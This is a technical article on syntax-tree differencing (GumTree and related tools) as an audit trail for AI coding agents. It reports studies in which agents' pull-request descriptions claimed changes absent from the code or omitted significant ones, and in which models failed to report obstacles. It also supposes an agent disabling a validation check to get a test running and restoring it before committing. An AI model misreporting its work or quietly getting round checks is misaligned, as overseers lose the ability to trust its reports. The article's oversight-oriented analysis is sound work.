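# Syntax-tree edit scripts as an audit trail for coding agents, and the behaviour changes they miss

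## Syntax trees, edit scripts and what an audit trail must show

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is a tree that represents the grammatical structure of a program, with one node for each construct in the code. Syntax-tree differencing tools build a tree for each of two versions of a program and compute an edit script, a list of insert, delete, update and move actions that turns the old tree into the new one. Researchers have mainly used edit scripts to study how software changes over the years. Now that AI systems write and submit code with little supervision, the scripts could also serve as an audit trail, a record from which a third party can later establish what changed, who changed it and who approved it.

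### Commits, pull requests and coding agents

Most software projects keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git. A developer saves a finished piece of work as a commit, which stores the state of the project's files along with the author's name, the date, a short message and a pointer to the previous commit. To get commits into the main body of code, the developer opens a pull request with a title and a description. Other people read the request, comment on it, and then merge it or turn it down.

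A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little or no step-by-step direction. The agent usually writes the commit messages and the pull request description as well as the code. A reviewer therefore works from the agent's account of the change and a comparison of the files before and after it. By default that comparison is a line diff, which lists the lines found only in the old file and those found only in the new one.

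### One function as text and as a tree

Falleri, Morandat and colleagues (2014), in *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing*, introduced a differencing tool named GumTree and explained it with a very short Java method:

```java
public String foo(int i) {
    if (i == 0) return "Foo!";
}
```

The method takes a whole number `i` and returns the text "Foo!" if that number is zero. Its tree has fifteen nodes:

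```
MethodDeclaration
  Modifier: public
  SimpleType: String
    SimpleName: String
  SimpleName: foo
  SingleVariableDeclaration
    PrimitiveType: int
    SimpleName: i
  Block
    IfStatement
      InfixExpression: ==
        SimpleName: i
        NumberLiteral: 0
      ReturnStatement
        StringLiteral: Foo!
```

The word before the colon is the node's label, or grammatical type, and the text after the colon is its value. The zero in the code, for example, becomes a node with the label `NumberLiteral` and the value `0`. Some nodes, such as `Block`, have a label but no value because they hold no text beyond what their children hold. Spaces, line breaks and semicolons have no nodes.

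The parser checks only grammar, so it can build a tree for a program that does not run. This method, for example, returns nothing when `i` is not zero. A compiler would reject it because Java requires a method of this kind to return something on every path.

Now suppose that someone edits the method:

```java
private String foo(int i) {
    if (i == 0) return "Baz";
    else if (i == -1) return "Foo!";
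}
```

A line diff of the two versions contains two deletions and three additions:

```diff
-public String foo(int i) {
-    if (i == 0) return "Foo!";
+private String foo(int i) {
+    if (i == 0) return "Baz";
+    else if (i == -1) return "Foo!";
```

This diff is correct, and for five lines it is readable. But a line is an arbitrary unit. The first pair of lines differs by a single word, which the reader has to find. The diff also can't show that `return "Foo!"` appears in both versions in different places, because it can only add and delete lines.

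GumTree first builds a mapping, which pairs nodes of the old tree with nodes of the new one, and then derives the edit script from it. For this edit, the script has nine actions.

| Action | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Puts a new node at a given position under a given parent | Seven nodes: a new return statement with its text "Baz", and an `IfStatement` with the four nodes of its condition `i == -1` |
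| Delete | Removes a node that has no children | None |
| Update | Replaces a node's value and keeps its label | `Modifier` goes from `public` to `private` |
| Move | Takes a node, with everything beneath it, to a new position | `return "Foo!"` goes from the old `if` to the new one |

How much an edit script shows depends on how finely the parser divides the code. Falleri and colleagues give the example of a programmer who changes `return "Foo!";` to `return "Foo!" + i;`. If the parser stores the whole statement as one node, the script contains a single update to the statement's text. With a finer tree, the script contains an inserted `+` and an inserted `i`, which is what the programmer typed.

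### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent's description of its work is generated text and isn't guaranteed to match the files. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, relays that the models performed much like their predecessor on most alignment evaluations, with the unreported obstacles as the exception.

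Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents on how well the description matched the code. Their rough score checks whether the kinds of file mentioned in the description are among those that changed, whether the description's length suits the amount of code, and whether its wording suits the type of task. It flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, about three quarters of the flags were right, but the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, so the true rate may well be higher than 1.7%.

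The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed changes that were not in the code, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Some of the missing code may be work that the agent never committed, since Gong and colleagues advise users to verify that agents commit their changes and reviewers to check that the diff is not empty. In pull requests for refactoring, which is restructuring that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, omission was the most common fault, at 40.5%. Omissions are a particular problem there because a reviewer who expects no change in behaviour has a reason to read quickly.

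Other studies are more favourable to the agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how close descriptions were in meaning to the diffs and concluded that the agents' descriptions were generally coherent with their edits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found agents better than humans at describing single commits but worse at summarising a whole pull request. These results fit with a mismatch rate of a few per cent. They aren't enough for an auditor, though, because similarity in meaning mostly measures whether a description is on the right subject. A description can score well on this measure and still omit one altered threshold. The agents' accounts are probably right most of the time, but a reader can't pick out the wrong ones from the accounts alone.

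An edit script is computed from the files, so it doesn't depend on what the agent chose to mention. If an agent claims a fix that it never saved, the script is empty. The script is less helpful when an agent doesn't report an obstacle. If a missing file stopped the agent, no syntax tree contains a node for the missing file, and a reader could notice at most that the function in question hasn't changed.

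### What an audit trail needs

An audit trail has to be complete, meaning it includes every change the agent made, but edit scripts can miss some changes. A differencing tool compares two versions of one file at a time and needs a parser for each programming language, so it produces no script for a change to settings or data in a format it can't parse. Agents also run commands, which can alter a database or a server without changing any file in the project.

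Accuracy is harder to judge, because a script can produce the right tree and still misdescribe what the programmer did. Any valid script turns the old tree into the new one, but many different scripts can do this. In the `foo` example, instead of moving `return "Foo!"` and inserting a new return statement for "Baz", a script could update the text "Foo!" to "Baz" and insert a second `return "Foo!"` under the new condition. That script also has nine actions (two updates and seven insertions). According to the first script, the programmer reassigned an existing result to a different input, while according to the second, the programmer changed the result and added a new case. The two files alone don't show which happened. Falleri and colleagues use rules of thumb to look for the script that best reflects the developer's intent, so an edit script is a reconstruction of the change and may be mistaken.

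The trail must also show who made each change and who approved it, which an edit script doesn't record. Git stores an author's name with each commit, but it takes the name from the settings on the author's own machine, so firm evidence of who did what has to come from elsewhere, such as a company's merge records.

Lastly, nobody should be able to alter the record without leaving a trace. Git computes each commit's fingerprint from its contents and the previous commit's fingerprint, so rewriting an old commit changes the fingerprints of all the commits that follow it. Anyone who kept a copy of the original fingerprints can detect the change. Someone with enough access can still replace the whole history, so the copy should be stored where the agent can't write to it. The edit script needs less protection because an auditor can recompute it if both versions of the file survive and the auditor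 knows which tool and settings produced the original.

### When an edit changes behaviour

A trail could meet all of these requirements and still leave the reader unsure whether the program's behaviour has changed. A program's behaviour is the set of results that an observer can see for each possible input: the values it returns, the text it prints, the files it writes and the errors it raises. An edit is behaviour-altering if it changes the observable result for at least one input. What counts as observable is partly a matter of judgment. Running time, for instance, matters a great deal in some systems, but most discussions of refactoring don't count it.

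Suppose both versions of `foo` end with an extra line, `return null;`, so that they compile. For the input 0, the old version returns "Foo!" and the new one returns "Baz". For −1, the old version returns `null` and the new one returns "Foo!". The two versions agree on all the other values of Java's `int` type, which has about 4.3 billion, so a tester who tried a few thousand random inputs would almost certainly see no difference.

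The number of actions in a script is no guide to the change in behaviour either. If a programmer renames `i` to `n` throughout the original method, the script has two updates and the method behaves exactly as before. Changing `i == 0` to `i == 1` takes one update but changes the method's answer for both 0 and 1. All three updates give an existing node a new value, so a reader has to know what the names and numbers do in the program to tell which edit is harmless.

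No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

1. Suppose that a procedure did exist which could compare any two programs and always answer correctly whether they behave alike.
2. Take any program P and any input x. Write a program A that runs P on x, hides whatever P produces, and then prints "done". Write a program B that prints "done" straight away.
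3. If P stops on x, then A prints "done", just as B does. If P runs forever, A never prints anything. So A and B behave alike exactly when P stops on x.
4. The procedure could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which contradicts Turing's result. No such procedure exists.

This rules out a method that works for all programs. An answer is still possible in particular cases, and it is easier to prove that an edit changed behaviour than that it didn't. A single input on which the two versions differ proves a change, as the input 0 does for `foo`. Agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't rule out a difference on another, so proving that behaviour is unchanged requires testing every input or a mathematical proof. A tool that gives a verdict on every edit must therefore sometimes be wrong or restrict the programs it accepts.

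So there are three questions to ask of an edit script that someone offers as the record of a change:

1. Does the script contain the change?
2. Does it describe the change correctly?
3. Can a reader tell from it that the program's behaviour changed?

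## How GumTree computes an edit script from two versions of a file

GumTree first matches the old tree's nodes to the new tree's, then derives the edit actions mechanically from those matches. The quality of the script therefore depends almost entirely on the matching.

### Earlier algorithms

In 1989 Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published an algorithm that finds the shortest script of insertions, deletions and updates that turns one tree into another. RTED, a 2011 algorithm for the same problem, runs in time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Neither has a move action, so moving a block of twenty nodes from one function to another produces a script of twenty deletions and twenty insertions.

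Sudarshan Chawathe and colleagues added moves in 1996, in an algorithm for documents written in the typesetting language LaTeX. They also introduced the approach of first matching nodes by similarity and then deriving the script. Their matching relied on leaves that hold a lot of text, such as sentences. In a syntax tree, a leaf may be a single `i` or `0`, with hundreds of others just like it.

*Change Distilling* (Fluri, Würsch and colleagues, 2007) adapted Chawathe's algorithm to source code in a tool called ChangeDistiller. Its scripts differed in length from the minimum by 34% on average, compared with 79% for the original algorithm. ChangeDistiller treats each statement as one leaf so that leaves contain more text, but this means it can't show what changed inside a statement. GumTree was designed to match trees whose leaves are single names and numbers.

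### Why GumTree doesn't look for the shortest script

Finding the shortest edit script is NP-hard once moves are allowed, so no known algorithm handles every case in a time that stays manageable as the trees grow. Falleri and colleagues cite Philip Bille's 2005 survey for this result.

Two trees can represent the question of whether the numbers 2, 3, 3 and 4 divide into two groups with equal sums. The old tree has a root with four chains of identical nodes, containing 2, 3, 3 and 4 nodes. The new tree has a root with two chains of six such nodes each.

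1. The old tree has four leaves, one at the end of each chain, and the new tree has two. No single action can lower the number of leaves by more than one, so the script needs at least two actions.
2. In a script of exactly two actions, each action must lower the number of leaves. An insertion never does. A deletion can, but the trees have the same number of nodes, so every deletion would need an insertion to make up for it. Both actions must be moves.
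3. A move lowers the number of leaves only if it hangs one whole chain from the end of another. Moving part of a chain leaves a new leaf behind.
4. A script of two actions therefore exists exactly when whole chains join up into two chains of six, as 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 do here.

An algorithm that always found the shortest script would solve every puzzle of this kind, for any number of groups. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that the general puzzle is NP-hard, even when the numbers are small. This difficulty disappears without moves, because matched nodes must then keep their order and nesting, so an algorithm can solve the small subtrees first and reuse the answers.

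Another reason GumTree relies on rules of thumb is that Falleri and colleagues didn't think the shortest edit script was the right goal.

### Matching the two trees

In the paper, the `foo` method is in a class named `Test`, and the edited version returns "Bar" where the earlier listing has "Baz". The old tree has 19 nodes, 15 from the method and 4 from the class, and the new tree has 26.

GumTree starts at the two roots and searches downwards for identical subtrees, tallest first. A leaf has height 1, and any other node is one higher than its tallest child. When a subtree occurs once in each tree, GumTree maps all of its nodes to the matching nodes in the other tree. When there are several identical copies, it sets them aside and later pairs the copies whose parents have the most in common. Each comparison is quick because GumTree compares hashes, which are short values computed from the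 subtrees' contents.

This search skips subtrees shorter than a threshold called `minHeight`. Falleri and colleagues recommend a value of 2, so that a lone `i` doesn't match every other `i` in the file. Their pseudocode accepts only subtrees taller than the threshold, but their worked example depends on subtrees of height 2, so 2 must be the lowest height allowed. In that example, the search finds four subtrees containing ten nodes in total: the return type `String`, the parameter `int i`, the condition `i == 0` and the statement `return "Foo!"`.

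GumTree then goes through the old tree from the bottom up and looks for partners for the nodes that contain these pieces. A candidate must have the same label, have no partner yet and share some matched descendants with the old node. GumTree scores each candidate with the dice coefficient:

```
dice(t1, t2) = 2 × m / (d1 + d2)
```

Here `d1` and `d2` are the numbers of descendants of `t1` and `t2`, and `m` is the number of `t1`'s descendants that are matched to descendants of `t2`. The score ranges from 0, when no descendants are matched this way, to 1, when all descendants of both nodes are.

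The old `if` statement has five descendants, all of them already matched. The new file has two `if` statements to choose from:

- The outer one has 12 descendants, including all five partners, and scores 2 × 5 / (5 + 12) = 0.59.
- The inner one has 6 descendants, including the two nodes of `return "Foo!"`, and scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 6) = 0.36.

GumTree takes the best candidate and accepts it if its score is above a threshold called `minDice`. Falleri and colleagues recommend 0.5, reasoning that two containers with less than half their nodes in common are probably different. The outer `if` passes, as do the method's block, the method, the class and the file, with scores that rise from 0.63 to 0.84. The paper uses a `minDice` of 0.2 for this example, but 0.5 gives the same mapping because every accepted pair scores above 0.5.

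Each time GumTree accepts a pair of containers, it tries to recover more pairs from their descendants. It excludes the descendants that already have partners and runs RTED on the rest, provided that both remainders have fewer nodes than a third threshold, `maxSize`, which Falleri and colleagues recommend setting to 100. In the example, recovery adds four pairs: the two modifiers, the method name and the class name. Because `public` is now matched with `private`, the script updates that modifier instead of deleting one and inserting the other. After recovery, seven nodes in the new tree are still unmatched, while every node in the old tree has a partner.

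GumTree's worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of nodes in the larger tree. RTED's grows faster, but `maxSize` limits how much work it does. Without that limit, RTED ran out of memory or took more than ten seconds on about 17% of the changes when Falleri and colleagues ran it on whole files from two projects, Jenkins and jQuery. GumTree averaged 20 milliseconds per change on Jenkins and 74 on jQuery.

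### From the mapping to nine actions

GumTree derives the edit script with an algorithm from Chawathe and colleagues. The algorithm walks the new tree from the root. It inserts any node that has no match in the old tree, updates a matched old node if its value differs, and moves it if it has the wrong parent or is out of order among its siblings. Finally, it deletes the old nodes that have no match in the new tree.

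For `foo`, the paper lists the nine actions in this order:

| Step | Action | Node | New position or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert | A return statement | Second child of the old `if` |
| 2 | Insert | The text "Bar" | Under the new return statement |
| 3 | Insert | Another `if` statement | Third child of the old `if` |
| 4 | Insert | The comparison `==` | First child of the new `if` |
| 5 | Insert | The name `i` | Left side of the new comparison |
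| 6 | Insert | A minus sign | Right side of the new comparison |
| 7 | Insert | The number 1 | Under the minus sign |
| 8 | Move | `return "Foo!"` | Under the new `if`, just after its condition |
| 9 | Update | The method's modifier | `private` |

Neither version compiles as printed, but GumTree still produces a script because it only parses the code. If `return null;` is added to both versions so that they compile, `foo(0)` returns "Foo!" in the old version and "Bar" in the new one, while `foo(-1)` changes from returning `null` to returning "Foo!".

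A reader couldn't work out the change to `foo(0)` from the nine actions alone. They show a new `return "Bar"` under the old `if`, but not the condition that leads to it, `i == 0`, because that didn't change. In the paper's notation, the update also includes only the new value, `private`, and not the old one. Anyone who keeps edit scripts as a record therefore has to keep the old file with them.

### How good the scripts are

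Three of the researchers who built GumTree judged its output on 144 pairs of files from 16 open-source Java projects. They saw each script beside a line diff and the developer's commit message. All three agreed that GumTree helped them to understand the change in 122 cases, and at least two agreed in 137. A majority preferred GumTree to the line diff in 66 cases, preferred the line diff in 12, and rated them equal in 61. This was an easy test, because the raters were judging their own tool and had picked only revisions in which ChangeDistiller found a single change, while a pull request from a coding agent can contain hundreds.

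The team also ran 12,792 comparisons automatically, leaving out trees with more than 3,000 nodes. On fine-grained trees, GumTree's script was shorter than ChangeDistiller's in 81% of cases and longer in 1.4%. GumTree was also better at finding moves. In 130 cases, at least one tool's script consisted entirely of moves. GumTree produced such a script in 129 of them and ChangeDistiller in 78.

The results against RTED were less one-sided, with GumTree's script shorter in 23.6% of cases and longer in 17.1%. RTED doesn't look for moves, so where its script was shorter, GumTree had most likely missed a shorter script that its own actions allow. *SAT-DIFF* (2024), which presents a tool that uses a general-purpose logic solver for the matching, also found cases where GumTree missed the shortest script. It attributes one mismatch it examined to corner cases in GumTree's similarity scores, which it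 considers a particular problem in large trees.

Length may not be the right measure of an edit script. Decker, Al-Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *srcDiff*, call the shortest script a poor proxy for how well people understand a change. Their tool instead uses rules about how programmers usually edit code, even when this makes the script longer. In an earlier study by the same team, 69 participants compared the tool with GumTree and two line-based tools on fourteen Java changes and found it the most understandable overall, though the team was testing its own tool. For an auditor, the more important problem is that a short script can still rest on a wrong match, which a later tool, RefactoringMiner, tries to correct.

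### GumTree Simple

The recovery step takes up most of GumTree's running time. In *Fine-grained, accurate and scalable source differencing* (2024), Jean-Rémy Falleri and Matias Martinez replaced RTED in that step with a cheaper procedure and named the result GumTree Simple. Van Seventer (2025), in *Scalable Structural Code Diffs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes how it works. Once GumTree Simple has paired two containers, it looks at their unmatched children and tries three things in turn:

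1. It pairs children whose subtrees are identical.
2. It pairs children whose subtrees have the same shape but different values in the leaves, such as `public` and `private`.
3. It pairs children whose label occurs only once on each side, and then repeats the procedure inside each new pair.

Falleri and Martinez tested this on four datasets of changes in two programming languages. The median script was 50% smaller, and the whole process ran between 50 and 281 times faster. According to their conference slides, *Fine-grained, accurate and scalable source code differencing*, participants judged 90% of the smaller scripts to be better. The slides give the speedup as "between 50% and 300%", which looks like a mistake. Van Seventer rewrote GumTree Simple in Rust and compared it with an existing Rust version of the original. GumTree Simple used over 99% fewer processor cycles on everything after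 the top-down search, which fits the speedup of 50 to 281 times.

*Analyzing Iterative Improvements to Structural Code Diffs* (Mejer, 2025), another Delft thesis, found that GumTree Simple produced slightly longer scripts than the original on small trees, but shorter ones once the two trees had more than about 5,600 nodes in total. The original skips recovery wherever the remainder exceeds `maxSize`, so it misses many matching pairs in large files.

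GumTree Simple became the default in version 4 of the tool, according to the changelog in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of com.github.gumtreediff:client*. An auditor who recomputes an old edit script with a newer version may therefore get a different script from the same two files.

### How the settings change the script

The thresholds can have a large effect even on a change as small as the one to `foo`. Working through the published pseudocode by hand gives these scripts for the same two files:

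| Settings | Insert | Delete | Update | Move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended (`minDice` 0.5, `maxSize` 100) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Recovery switched off (`maxSize` 0) | 11 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Stricter containers (`minDice` 0.6) | 16 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 29 |

Without recovery, GumTree doesn't match the two modifiers, the method name or the class name. The script inserts new copies of all four, including the name `foo`, and later deletes the old ones. With `minDice` at 0.6, the two `if` statements don't match, because they score only 0.59. The nodes containing them then score too low as well, and the script rebuilds the class around four moved fragments. All three scripts correctly turn the old tree into the new one, but a reader of the longest would think that someone had rewritten the class.

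Martinez, Falleri and Monperrus (2020), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing*, studied the effect on real code. They built a tool that tries many combinations of settings and keeps the one that produces the shortest scripts on average, and they tested it with 405 million comparisons over 100,000 pairs of Java files. The paper's later version reports that a new configuration shortened the script in 21.8% of the cases evaluated, so for roughly one change in five, the script depends on settings that few users look at. Because the study judged scripts only by length, it can't show that the new ones were closer to what the programmers did.

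GumTree's default `maxSize` has also risen, from the 100 recommended in the 2014 paper to the 1,000 reported by Martinez and colleagues. In Mejer's tests, this increase made GumTree far slower but produced better scripts on medium-sized trees.

The edit script also depends on the parser. GumTree can build a Java tree with any of four parsers, and Martinez and colleagues found that one of them, Spoon, produces more nodes than another, JDT, so the same edit gives different scores against the same thresholds. Version 4 adds matchers whose parameters are set automatically for each input, so two files in one pull request may get different settings. Anyone who stores edit scripts as evidence should also record the tool's version, the parser, the matcher and the thresholds.

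### What a script guarantees

Applying the script to the old tree yields the new tree, however poor the mapping is, because the derivation deletes any unmatched old node and inserts any unmatched new one. A bad match only makes the script longer or more confusing. An auditor can check this mechanically by applying the script and comparing the result with the new file's tree. If they are identical, the script accounts for every difference between the old and new trees, but not for changes to text that the parser discards, such as comments.

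There is no such guarantee for the steps in between. After the third action in the `foo` script, the old `if` statement has four children: its condition, `return "Bar"`, an empty new `if` and `return "Foo!"`. A Java `if` can have at most three: a condition, a branch and an `else` branch. The tree becomes legal again only when later actions move `return "Foo!"` and fill in the new condition.

Erdweg, Szabó and Pacak (2021), in *Concise, Type-Safe, and Efficient Structural Diffing*, object that a script in Chawathe's style can produce invalid trees partway through. Their example turns `(a - b) + (c * d)` into `d + (c * (a - b))` in two moves. After the first move, the multiplication has three operands and the addition has one. Software that stores a multiplication as a node with exactly two operands can't represent that tree, so it can't carry out the script.

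Their own tool, truediff, splits each move into a detachment and an attachment:

| Operation | Detached pieces | Empty places |
|---|---|---|
| Detach `a - b` from the addition | `a - b` | Left of `+` |
| Detach `d` from the multiplication | `a - b` and `d` | Left of `+`, right of `*` |
| Attach `d` to the addition | `a - b` | Right of `*` |
| Attach `a - b` to the multiplication | None | None |

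Erdweg and colleagues set two conditions for a valid patch and prove that a script meeting both always runs to the end and produces a well-typed tree. First, the script must be well-typed, which means that it attaches only detached pieces, only to empty places and only where the grammar allows that kind of piece, and that it leaves nothing detached or empty at the end. Second, the script must comply with the tree it is applied to. Every existing node that it detaches or removes must have the position and label that the script gives, and every new node needs an identifier that isn't already in use.

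The compliance condition would be useful in an audit trail, because checking it catches many cases in which someone applies a script to the wrong version of a file. truediff's updates and removals also include the old values, which GumTree's notation leaves out. Even so, truediff's scripts were about as long as GumTree's on the history of a popular Python project, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the trees. But "well-typed" refers only to the form of the tree, so changing `i == 0` to `i == 1` passes every check.

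Neither tool records how the edit happened. The order of the actions comes from how the algorithm walks the tree, so `foo` gets the same nine actions whether an agent typed the new condition first or last. The script also covers only the differences between the two versions, so if an agent switches off a validation check to get a test running and restores it before committing, neither change appears. To see the steps, an operator has to log the agent's commands, or save the file after every edit and compute a script for each consecutive pair of versions.

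## Edits that keep the tree's shape, in a study of agent-written code

A leaf-only change edits only a program's names, values or formatting, so it alters at most the leaves of the syntax tree and keeps the tree's shape. A structural change adds, removes or rearranges constructs. Researchers who measure how often code changes sometimes count only structural changes, because a project can restyle thousands of lines without altering what they do. An audit trail that recorded only structural changes would miss some important edits, since changing one number can alter a program's results.

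### Counting later changes to agents' code

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines how long code from coding agents stays unmodified after a project accepts it. Earlier studies had disagreed, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the disagreement came from how each study measured survival. They took 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 open-source projects, removed third-party and machine-generated code, and followed the remaining 644,177 added lines until the end of 2025.

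The study followed each line by running Git's `blame` command in reverse. This finds the last commit that still contains the line, even if someone has moved it or renamed its file. The next commit is the one that changed or deleted it. The study counted only the first modification to each line and found 149,468. In a manual check of about 300 lines, weighted to match the wider set, 98.7% of the reported modifications were real.

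Devin, an agent that developers hand whole tasks to, wrote 87,634 of the lines. Four agents that work under varying degrees of human supervision (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Cursor) wrote 177,787, and human developers working on the same set of projects wrote the rest.

The modifications are later edits to this code, mostly by humans. Of the 2,070 commits that modified agents' lines, 1,816 (87.7%) came from human accounts. That share drops to 83.7% if commits that name an agent as co-author are counted as the agent's. The study's figures therefore mainly describe how people maintain agent-written code, and they don't show how often agents' own edits are leaf-only.

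Rahman and colleagues counted the modifications in two ways. One count includes every change to a line, even a change of spacing, and the other includes only structural changes. To identify structural changes, they used tree-sitter, a parsing tool that supports many programming languages, to find the smallest function, method or class around the modified line. They then looked for a function, method or class with the same name in the new version and compared the shapes of the two trees.

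The study uses a structural count because restyling can dominate a count of every change, where a line changed by an automatic formatter counts as much as a line of rewritten logic. If projects restyle one group's code more often, that code will seem shorter-lived only because of formatting habits.

A commit to the open-source project lingo.dev restyled 128 lines that Devin had written so that a failing automated check would pass. The count of all modifications to Devin's code is 128, while the structural count is 17. A keyword classifier that the researchers tested labelled the commit as a bug fix because its message begins with "fix:".

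### The discount example

The study illustrates its two kinds of change with a Python function that takes 10% off a price:

```python
def apply_discount(price):
    x = price * 0.9
    return x
```

A developer renames the variable and changes the number:

```python
def apply_discount(price):
    discounted = price * 0.8
    return discounted
```

Rahman and colleagues class this edit as leaf-only. They say the function still does the same thing in the same order, because it computes one value and returns it. The steps are the same, but the result for a price of 100 changes from 90 to 80.

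Suppose the function is in a larger file that is otherwise unchanged, so that GumTree pairs each node of the old function with its counterpart in the new one. The edit script then has three updates:

| Action | Node | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Variable name in the assignment | `x` | `discounted` |
| Update | Number in the multiplication | `0.9` | `0.8` |
| Update | Variable name in the return statement | `x` | `discounted` |

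The three actions have the same form, and nothing in the script shows that only the second changes the price. Without the old values, which GumTree's notation omits, a reader couldn't tell whether the discount had gone up or down.

A reader also can't judge the updates one at a time. The two name changes are harmless together, but if the developer had made only the first, the function would try to return a variable `x` that no longer exists, and Python would normally stop with an error.

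The full script is a complete and correct record here. A summary that lists only changes to the tree's shape is empty, so someone relying on it wouldn't know that the discount had doubled.

The study's example of a structural change adds a condition, so that only prices above 100 get the larger discount:

```python
def apply_discount(price):
    if price > 100:
        return price * 0.8
    return price * 0.9
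```

The new condition changes the result only for prices above 100, while the leaf-only edit to the number changes it for every price except zero. A developer could also remove the variable and write `return price * 0.9` directly, which changes the tree's shape but none of the results.

| Version | Structural change? | Result for 100 | Result for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 90 | 180 |
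| New name and new number | No | 80 | 160 |
| New condition | Yes | 90 | 160 |
| Variable removed | Yes | 90 | 180 |

### How many edits a structural count leaves out

Leaf-only changes were a minority in all three groups, but they were about twice as common in Devin's code as in the rest:

| Who wrote the lines | Modified in any way | Structurally modified | Leaf-only share of classified modifications |
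|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 21.5% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Human-supervised agents | 20.1% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| Humans | 25.0% | 18.9% | 5.8% |

Developers modified a larger share of Devin's lines than of the supervised agents' lines, but a slightly smaller share when only structural changes are counted. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to projects often restyling Devin's code after merging it, for example to satisfy a formatter.

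A few commits may account for much of Devin's figure. The published percentages imply roughly 2,200 leaf-only changes to Devin's lines, so about 5% of them came from the lingo.dev commit alone.

The last column also includes deletions of lines and whole files, which are almost never leaf-only. Among edits that changed a line's text instead of removing the line, the leaf-only share is roughly a fifth for Devin, 9% for the supervised agents and 8% for humans.

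The researchers could classify only 81.4% of the 149,468 modifications. In the other 27,800 or so, the line was outside any named construct, the file didn't parse, or tree-sitter had no grammar for the language. The structural count treats these lines as structurally unmodified. This hardly affected the study's comparisons between groups, but for an auditor these lines are a larger gap than the leaf-only changes.

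To check the classification, one of the researchers labelled 383 modifications by hand without seeing the program's output. The labels matched in 93.7% of cases. Most modifications are structural, so many labels would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample included only 26 modifications that the program had classified as leaf-only, so the researcher labelled 70 more of them. The leaf-only label was right for 86.5% of the combined 96.

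This check tested only whether the tree's shape had changed. It supports the percentages in the table, but it doesn't show how many of the leaf-only changes altered the program's behaviour, like the new discount, and how many didn't, like the new variable name. Most may well be harmless restyling.

The method also misses many changes to values. It compares whole functions, so if a commit alters a threshold and adds an unrelated condition to the same function, the threshold's line counts as structurally modified. The program identifies statements outside functions by their text, so changing the number in a constant at the top of a file would probably count as structural, although the same edit inside a function would be leaf-only. The program agreed with the human labels on statements outside functions only 58.3% of the time.

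The study's use of the structural count is still reasonable. Twenty-four of its analyses could use either count, and in 19 of them both counts led to the same conclusion about how long agents' code lasts. In the other five, the choice of count affected whether a difference was statistically significant, but never its direction. Rahman and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and acknowledge that neither perfectly measures meaningful change.

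### Operators, strings and function names

Numbers are not the only small pieces of code that can change a result. These ordinary Python edits leave the arrangement of the code as it was:

| What changed | Old code | New code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | `round(total, 2)` | `round(total, 0)` | A total of 12.34 becomes 12.0 |
| Operator | `age >= 18` | `age > 18` | Someone aged exactly 18 no longer qualifies |
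| Text in a string | `open("log.txt", "a")` | `open("log.txt", "w")` | The program erases the old log instead of adding to it |
| Name of a called function | `min(price, limit)` | `max(price, limit)` | For 120 and 100, the result goes from 100 to 120 |

In an edit script, changing `min` to `max` looks just like renaming a variable, but the program then calls a different function.

Some genuine renames also change behaviour. In Python, a caller can pass a value by the parameter's name, as in `apply_discount(price=100)`. If a developer renames `price` to `amount` and updates only the function, this call fails. If the call is in another file, the edit script for the changed file wouldn't show it.

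A reviewing tool could therefore set aside renames it has checked and show a person every update to a number, a string or an operator. This would shorten the list but keep the change to the discount, which filtering by shape removes along with the rename.

Researchers in mutation testing make one-operator edits on purpose. They add small faults, called mutants, to a program to check whether its tests detect them. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) gives the example of changing `x >= y` to `x < y`. This reverses the result for every pair of numbers, whereas changing it to `x > y` alters the result only when the two are equal. The two edits are the same size in most syntax trees.

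For this reason, the study compares a mutant with a real vulnerability by running tests. It uses the Ochiai coefficient:

```
Ochiai(P1, P2) = |F1 ∩ F2| / √(|F1| × |F2|)
```

Here `F1` and `F2` are the sets of tests that fail on each version, and the numerator is the number of tests that fail on both. If one version fails four tests, the other fails nine, and three tests fail on both, the coefficient is 3 / √36 = 0.5. It is 1 when both versions fail exactly the same tests. It doesn't depend on how much code changed, but it reflects only behaviour that the tests exercise.

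### How the parser stores an operator

Whether an operator edit keeps the tree's shape depends on the parser. Suppose a developer changes `price * 0.9` to `price + 0.9`. The same edit can produce anything from no actions to four:

- **The operator is a value.** In the Java trees that GumTree's creators use as examples, a comparison is one node with the value `==`. If the parser stores multiplication the same way, the script has one update.
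- **The operator has its own node with a general label.** In an example tree from GNU's *Tree-sitter Language Grammar*, the expression `1 + 2` has three children: a number, an operator and another number. Changing the operator's text is again one update.
- **Each operator has its own label.** Python's *ast* module uses labels such as `Add` and `Mult` for operators, while it keeps numbers as values. Since the labels differ, GumTree would delete the `Mult` node and insert an `Add` node.
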